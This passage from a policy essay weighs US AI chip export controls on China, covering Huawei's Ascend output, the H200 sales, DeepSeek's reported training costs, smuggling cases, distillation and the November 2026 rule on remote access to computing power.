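The percentages roughly match *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), since 5.3% is about 19 to 1 and 2.2% is about 45 to 1. Chhabra's figures are harder to reconcile, because 100 times as many chips, each four times as good, would give American firms up to 400 times as much computing power. His testimony cites two Trump officials, including BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, who had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. A hundredfold lead over that would mean 20 million American chips. If Huawei made only 200,000 chips, its reported revenue for the year would also come to $37,500 per chip, which is high for a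 second-best product, even allowing for sales of whole systems. Huawei probably made more than Kessler expected, and Chhabra's hundredfold figure is more plausible as a measure of total computing power than as a count of chips.

The officials who expected millions of Ascend chips were arguing for a different policy, on the grounds that withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little if Huawei could soon supply the whole Chinese market. Even if their forecast was right, the United States could still have a large lead, because a million weak processors may do only the work of a few hundred thousand strong ones.

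Evidence from 2026 so far supports the lower estimates. The reported target of 750,000 is well short of several million, though it covers only the 950PR and not other Ascend models. Huawei still cannot meet demand. It raised the price of the 950DT, a version with faster memory, by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply was falling short. Huawei's expected sales for the whole year equal about ten days of Nvidia's data center revenue, which reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. Revenue is a rough measure of computing power, since prices differ and Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment. Still, Huawei can grow by 60% and lose ground, because Nvidia's data center revenue grew by 110% over the year.

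The defenders' forecasts were less accurate on the quality of individual chips. In a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, Chris McGuire said that Huawei would not field a chip as capable as Nvidia's H200 until 2028. Six months later, industry analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, behind the H200 in both calculation and memory speed. Huawei has also moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027. Volume production may come later than the launch, but McGuire's schedule now looks too slow.

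### Whether China needed the push

Chhabra's answer to the critics is that China was going to build its own chips anyway. He described its method to ChinaTalk as "buy it until you can make it", after which it expels the American supplier and then uses subsidies to take customers abroad. Michael Horowitz said at the Council on Foreign Relations that selling into China had failed to drive out domestic rivals in every other product category for 20 to 30 years. That is too sweeping, because China has bought Western airliners for decades, and the C919, the passenger jet it built to replace them, still needs Western engines. But electric cars, the example Sullivan uses, did follow the pattern Chhabra describes.

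Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Chhabra dates the decisive break to the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, after which dependence on America was "a bad bet" for Beijing. He thus concedes part of the objection, that American restrictions hardened China's resolve, but the restrictions he names came before the controls he helped design.

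The 2022 controls had more effect on China's companies than on its government. Chinese internet firms preferred Nvidia's chips and bought them for as long as they could. Once Washington showed that it could cut them off at any time, they had a commercial reason to help Huawei, which no industrial plan had given them. The national chip fund also grew. Its third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, roughly as much as the first two rounds combined. But Beijing had already made the second round larger than the first before the controls existed, so the controls can't account for all of the growth.

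The rules on equipment, American staff and foreign-made tools, by contrast, took away things that Chinese factories needed, although allies adopted their rules late enough for China to stockpile. The objection is mainly about the ban on chips, which increases demand for Chinese processors. The ban on machines limits how many China can make, and that effect appears stronger at present. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so keeping Nvidia out adds few sales this year. It mostly lets Huawei charge more and gives SMIC confidence to build.

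SMIC's expansion could change that balance. The company plans to raise its capacity for 7- and 5-nanometer chips fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding two dedicated factories. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made a working chip. If Chinese toolmakers succeed, the money and customers that the chip ban sent to Huawei will matter much more than they do now, so the critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026.

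### Selling the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration tried the alternative in July 2025, when it said it would license sales of the H20, three months after restricting them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Rush Doshi, a former NSC official, said China had not asked for the H20. Chinese regulators soon questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Chhabra told the Senate that the only addiction Beijing would accept was other countries' addiction to China.

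On 8 December 2025, six days after that hearing, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the US government taking 25%. Yang (2025) reports in *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China* that the White House said it still had a strict export control regime and would inspect the chips in the United States first. Supporters hoped that Nvidia would draw money and technical feedback away from Chinese chipmakers. Four days after the announcement, Sacks was already unsure, saying "They're rejecting our chips" and suggesting that Beijing wanted independence in semiconductors.

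Sullivan called the decision "nuts" and said China's leaders "can't believe their luck". In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, from January 2026, he argued that China had enough power, money and talent but lacked chips, which Trump was supplying. Alibaba and Tencent could now use American processors to sell Chinese models around the world, the opposite of what Sacks wanted. Sullivan expected Nvidia to gain orders at first and then lose out to a competitor it had helped. He admitted that his team's planning exercises had never considered that Washington might roll back the controls, and said this was possibly "a failure of imagination".

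Chinese companies did not receive large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips. BIS began reviewing export applications individually in January and Washington approved ten buyers, but the two governments set conflicting conditions. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. The first deliveries, in the quarter to July, made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Sales rose in the next quarter, but Nvidia then stopped shipping. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, AsiaOne reports.

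Beijing's response badly damages the argument for dependence. Nvidia can't win back customers whose government won't let them buy, and China is now reserving its market for Huawei on its own initiative. Huang could still answer that Beijing felt able to do this only because the controls had given Huawei three years to improve. Chinese firms did buy Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 in large numbers when domestic chips were worse, but that fits "buy it until you can make it" equally well. The two accounts differ over how soon Huawei's chips would have become good enough if Nvidia had stayed in the market, and the failed H200 sales came too late to settle that question.

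Sullivan's forecast was also wrong, at least for 2026, because he assumed China would take whatever chips it could get. Phillips-Robins came closer when he predicted a trickle, although he expected American officials to cause much of the delay. If Sullivan is right that chips are China's main constraint, Beijing is holding back its own AI companies to protect its chipmaker. Beijing can also reverse this policy. The chips in Hong Kong might add nearly as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 target for the 950PR. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that without any American limits China would buy over two million H200s in a year, enough to cut America's lead in installed compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times.

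### What a delay is worth

How much Huawei's progress matters depends partly on how long a transformation by AI would take, which Chhabra and Treasury forecast differently. If the controls set Chinese chipmaking back by two years, the delay covers most of a three-year transformation but only a tenth of a twenty-year one. People who agree on the facts about Huawei can therefore disagree about the policy.

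Chhabra's three-year forecast runs to September 2028. He told ChinaTalk that people should discount such forecasts, but that even a 60% or 70% chance called for a different national strategy. The case for a slower timetable is that economies take time to put a model's abilities to use. Companies have to reorganize their work, and armies have to test new equipment and retrain people, which has taken decades with earlier technologies. Chhabra accepts some of this, and has said that the state of American manufacturing and defense production worries him more than almost anything else.

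AI has progressed faster since Chhabra spoke than most forecasters expected. His main evidence then was that Anthropic's engineers used its coding model for about 90% of their tasks. AI systems now complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This makes his timetable for capabilities look more reasonable than it did in 2025, though it is weaker evidence about how quickly armies and industries will change. It also makes the next two years of chip supply more valuable to both countries, which is a problem for Beijing as well as for those who favor selling chips to China. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028, the year Chhabra's forecast falls due.

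## DeepSeek, smuggling and whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, from January 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by a hedge fund, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office. R1 roughly matched o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, because investors took DeepSeek's low reported costs to mean that AI companies would need fewer chips. Critics of the controls concluded that more than two years of restrictions had failed to keep China from the frontier of AI.

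### The $5.6 million model

The cost figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model it built R1 on. Training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives roughly $5.6 million. It used 2,048 chips, so training would have taken about 57 days.

This figure covers one successful run. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and test runs, and the figure also omits salaries and the further training that produced R1. It is based on the price of renting the chips. Buying 2,048 of them at around $30,000 each would cost about $60 million, and DeepSeek probably had many more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation.

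Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a January 2025 essay that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older, and cost about as much as expected given how quickly training was getting cheaper. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, but he was right that many headlines had compared the cost of a single DeepSeek training run with American labs' entire budgets.

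### A chip designed to fit the rules

Nvidia's H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The October 2022 controls covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits, and the slower data exchange put the H800 below one of them, so it was legal to sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for managing communication and moved data while the rest of the chip was calculating, so the slower links did little to hold them back.

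CSIS faults BIS for restricting chips by how fast they exchange data, because the limit was easy to get around. Manufacturers could understate that speed, or sell a chip with an adjustable speed that the buyer raised later. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that BIS dropped this limit in its October 2023 revision.

V3 is therefore evidence that the limit was badly drawn, but it is little evidence of how a Chinese lab would have done under the stricter rules that followed. The officials who designed the controls are still responsible for that limit. The gap was open for only a year, but chips bought during it kept working long afterwards.

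### The gap in late 2026

Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the best public American models by some months. In a 2026 interview with Estevez, The Wire China said that Chinese companies were level with their American rivals by some measures, though the gap might have widened recently. The full American lead is probably larger, because the leading US labs have stronger unreleased models.

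It is less clear which chips these models depend on. DeepSeek's 2026 model can run on Huawei's chips, but The Wire China notes reports that DeepSeek trained it on restricted Nvidia chips. A senior Trump administration official had told Reuters in February that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100 and barred from China. If that is true, the controls failed to stop DeepSeek from using them, and the model is poor evidence that China can do without American hardware.

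### Compared with a China that had the chips

Chhabra thinks critics should be comparing China's progress with what it could have done with more chips. He asked ChinaTalk where China would be "if they had the talent, the energy, and also had the chips", and answered that the United States would be in a much tighter race. Amodei also read DeepSeek as a reason to keep the controls. Estevez told The Wire China that officials had "recognized that there would not be a huge gap" and wanted only the largest gap they could sustain. That aim is more modest than the widening gap NSC officials expected in 2022. No wide gap has opened between the public models.

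Chinese labs could trail by only a few months and still be very short of chips. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, grows tenfold a year. A lab with 1/R of the leader's compute and equally good methods then trails by log₁₀(R) years. With a quarter of the compute it is about seven months behind, and with a tenth it is a year behind. The growth rate is only illustrative, and real models also differ in data and talent. But a gap of some months is what one would expect if the controls had denied Chinese labs most of the chips they wanted. It also follows that denying a rival three quarters of its compute delays it by only months, so the policy is valuable only if a delay of that length matters a lot.

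Supporters of Chhabra's argument can answer any Chinese success by saying that it would have been greater without the controls, so the argument is useful only if some evidence could count against it. If chips are the constraint, Chinese labs should pay extra for foreign computing power, struggle to serve their customers, and slow down when they lose access. It would count against the argument if they left good chips idle, or if they kept catching up with American labs while their share of the world's compute fell.

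Chinese firms have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to training with less compute than its American rivals used. These statements have some credibility because neither was addressed to the US government, and a company gains little by publicizing its weaknesses.

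In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked computing power, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). This is weaker evidence that the controls slowed Chinese AI, since demand had surged and American labs run short of chips too. Beijing also contributed to the 2026 shortage by blocking most imports of the H200.

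The most direct evidence comes from Moonshot's use of chips abroad. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centers were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast from anonymous sources, but if it is accurate, Chhabra is right that access to chips determines how fast Chinese AI advances. However, Moonshot had that access until November 2026 because the controls he helped design did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

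### Better methods and borrowed answers

Some of China's success comes from more efficient models and has little to do with how many chips it has. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, says its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs like models three or four times as large.

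Critics add that Chinese engineers became more efficient because chips were scarce. This clearly happened in one case, since DeepSeek wouldn't have needed its workaround for slow links between chips if it had been using H100s. But that work mostly recovered what H100 buyers already had. DeepSeek also published its methods, and a technique that halves the compute a model needs lets a lab with more chips do twice as much. Better methods help a follower keep up for a while, but they don't remove the advantage of having more hardware.

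Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is harder for the defenders to dismiss. It gives a developer some of the benefit of a rival's compute without the need to buy chips. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese labs use it "to stay right on our heels" and make up for their lack of compute. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Others doubt how much of Chinese labs' progress distillation explains. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some credited the company's own innovations.

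Z.AI's experience suggests that distillation matters. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source cited by The Business Times. The effect of the chip controls is therefore harder to measure, because the safeguards tightened at about the same time as the rules on overseas computing. If Chinese labs slowed down in 2027, the slowdown alone would not show which one caused it.

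### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from press reports of smuggling networks, resellers' offers and similar evidence, and had to make assumptions about how much of the trade this evidence missed.

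Court cases give firmer evidence of smuggling, but they cover a smaller amount. The table shows what prosecutors alleged when they announced the cases, except for the guilty plea in Texas.

| Case | Allegation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Two people shipped H100s and other chips through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people sent 400 A100s to China and tried to send newer chips | About $3.9 million in payments from China |
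| Texas, December 2025 | A network exported or tried to export H100s and H200s under false labels; one businessman pleaded guilty | At least $160 million |
| New York, March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion in sales to that company, with at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks |

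Smugglers mostly use shell companies and false paperwork, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some buyers are organizations that Washington has specifically barred. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. When The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched and said it followed up every tip. Huang's general denial is untenable after the guilty plea in Texas, though the plea doesn't show that Nvidia knew of the scheme.

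Estevez told The Wire China that smuggling amounts to "a little drip here, a little drip there" and cannot supply the volume China needs. He may be right about the country as a whole, but smuggling can supply enough for a single lab, because 140,000 chips would make 68 clusters the size of the one that trained V3.

Estevez was franker about enforcement. BIS has about 175 agents, which he said is too few to stop chips that foreign factories ship legally to one country and smugglers then move to another. Such chips may never pass through an American port. The agency has two export enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, but Estevez thinks the chips have to be stopped before they get that far. He also said BIS had lost experienced staff under the second Trump administration.

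### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore and sending its data over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this "a path of least resistance" around the controls. Renting chips this way was generally legal until November 2026. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

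Estevez considers remote access a bigger risk than smuggling. The AI diffusion rule had placed conditions on remote access, but they lapsed with the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over rented computing, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. The bill still needs the Senate's approval.

The controversy over Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, involves both practices. US authorities suspect it of helping to move Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal. The New York Times has reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor. Renting out chips that way could have been lawful at the time. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

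The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to an official statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The next month Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, American agents inspected its premises, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The public learned of most of this only in November 2026. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other organizations in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. A listing is not a finding of guilt, and BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

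Congress wants to know why the listing took so long and whether Nvidia influenced the case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says his department, State and Defense had spent months urging Commerce to act, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted BIS investigators in August 2025. He testified that he wanted to learn what was happening and offer information, and that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. A Commerce official said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had told the investigators to proceed "strictly by the book". Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

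### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access in the same week as the official statement on Megaspeed, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) takes the unusual step of crediting the Treasury Department and the NSC with writing the rule. Four years earlier, Treasury had been the main opponent of broad chip controls.

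The rule regulates the chips rather than their rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on BIS's processing scale, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centers count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the other main changes. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

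The threshold would catch a cluster like the one that trained V3, which was nearly three times the limit. But a lab could repeat that run on 750 chips in about five months, and it might rent that many from each of several unconnected companies. The rule will do more to hold back the largest new models than to stop Chinese labs from training abroad. Enforcement also depends on what an exporter knows about its customers, who may use subsidiaries to hide their identity.

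The Business Times reports that some data center owners in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Z.AI's flagship model, already late, could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

### Enforce the controls or drop them

If 175 agents cannot stop smuggling, the controls may mainly hurt companies that obey them. Estevez says enforceability was one of the tests his team applied before issuing a rule, and remote access plainly failed it. Each fix also widens the controls. The November rule puts new burdens on five countries that are not accused of anything, much as the AI diffusion rule did.

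But dropping the controls would replace smuggling with open sales. The Institute for Progress expected China to buy over two million H200s a year if Washington set no limits. The middle CNAS estimate of smuggled chips is about 7% of that number. The two figures cover different years and chips, and China might not buy so many, since Beijing has refused the H200. Even so, smuggling could make the ban on sales pointless only if it were near the top of the CNAS range. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without the manufacturer's support.

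Most people angered by the Megaspeed affair want more enforcement. Senator Maria Cantwell told Lutnick that America cannot keep its lead if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Chris McGuire, Chhabra's former NSC colleague, joined 14 others in asking the Justice Department to examine what Nvidia knew about smuggling, according to ChinaTechNews's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

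Chhabra had already told the Senate in December 2025 that the Biden administration's actions were not "decisive or rapid enough", and that controls on physical chips were "necessary but insufficient". He named rented computing as a loophole but did not propose a detailed rule. He specifically asked the government to consider restricting Chinese-headquartered companies' access to the most advanced American models. Three months earlier, Anthropic had stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated. An industry-wide rule would make distillation harder and keep Anthropic from losing those customers to American rivals. The November rule applies a similar ownership test to chips but does not restrict access to models.
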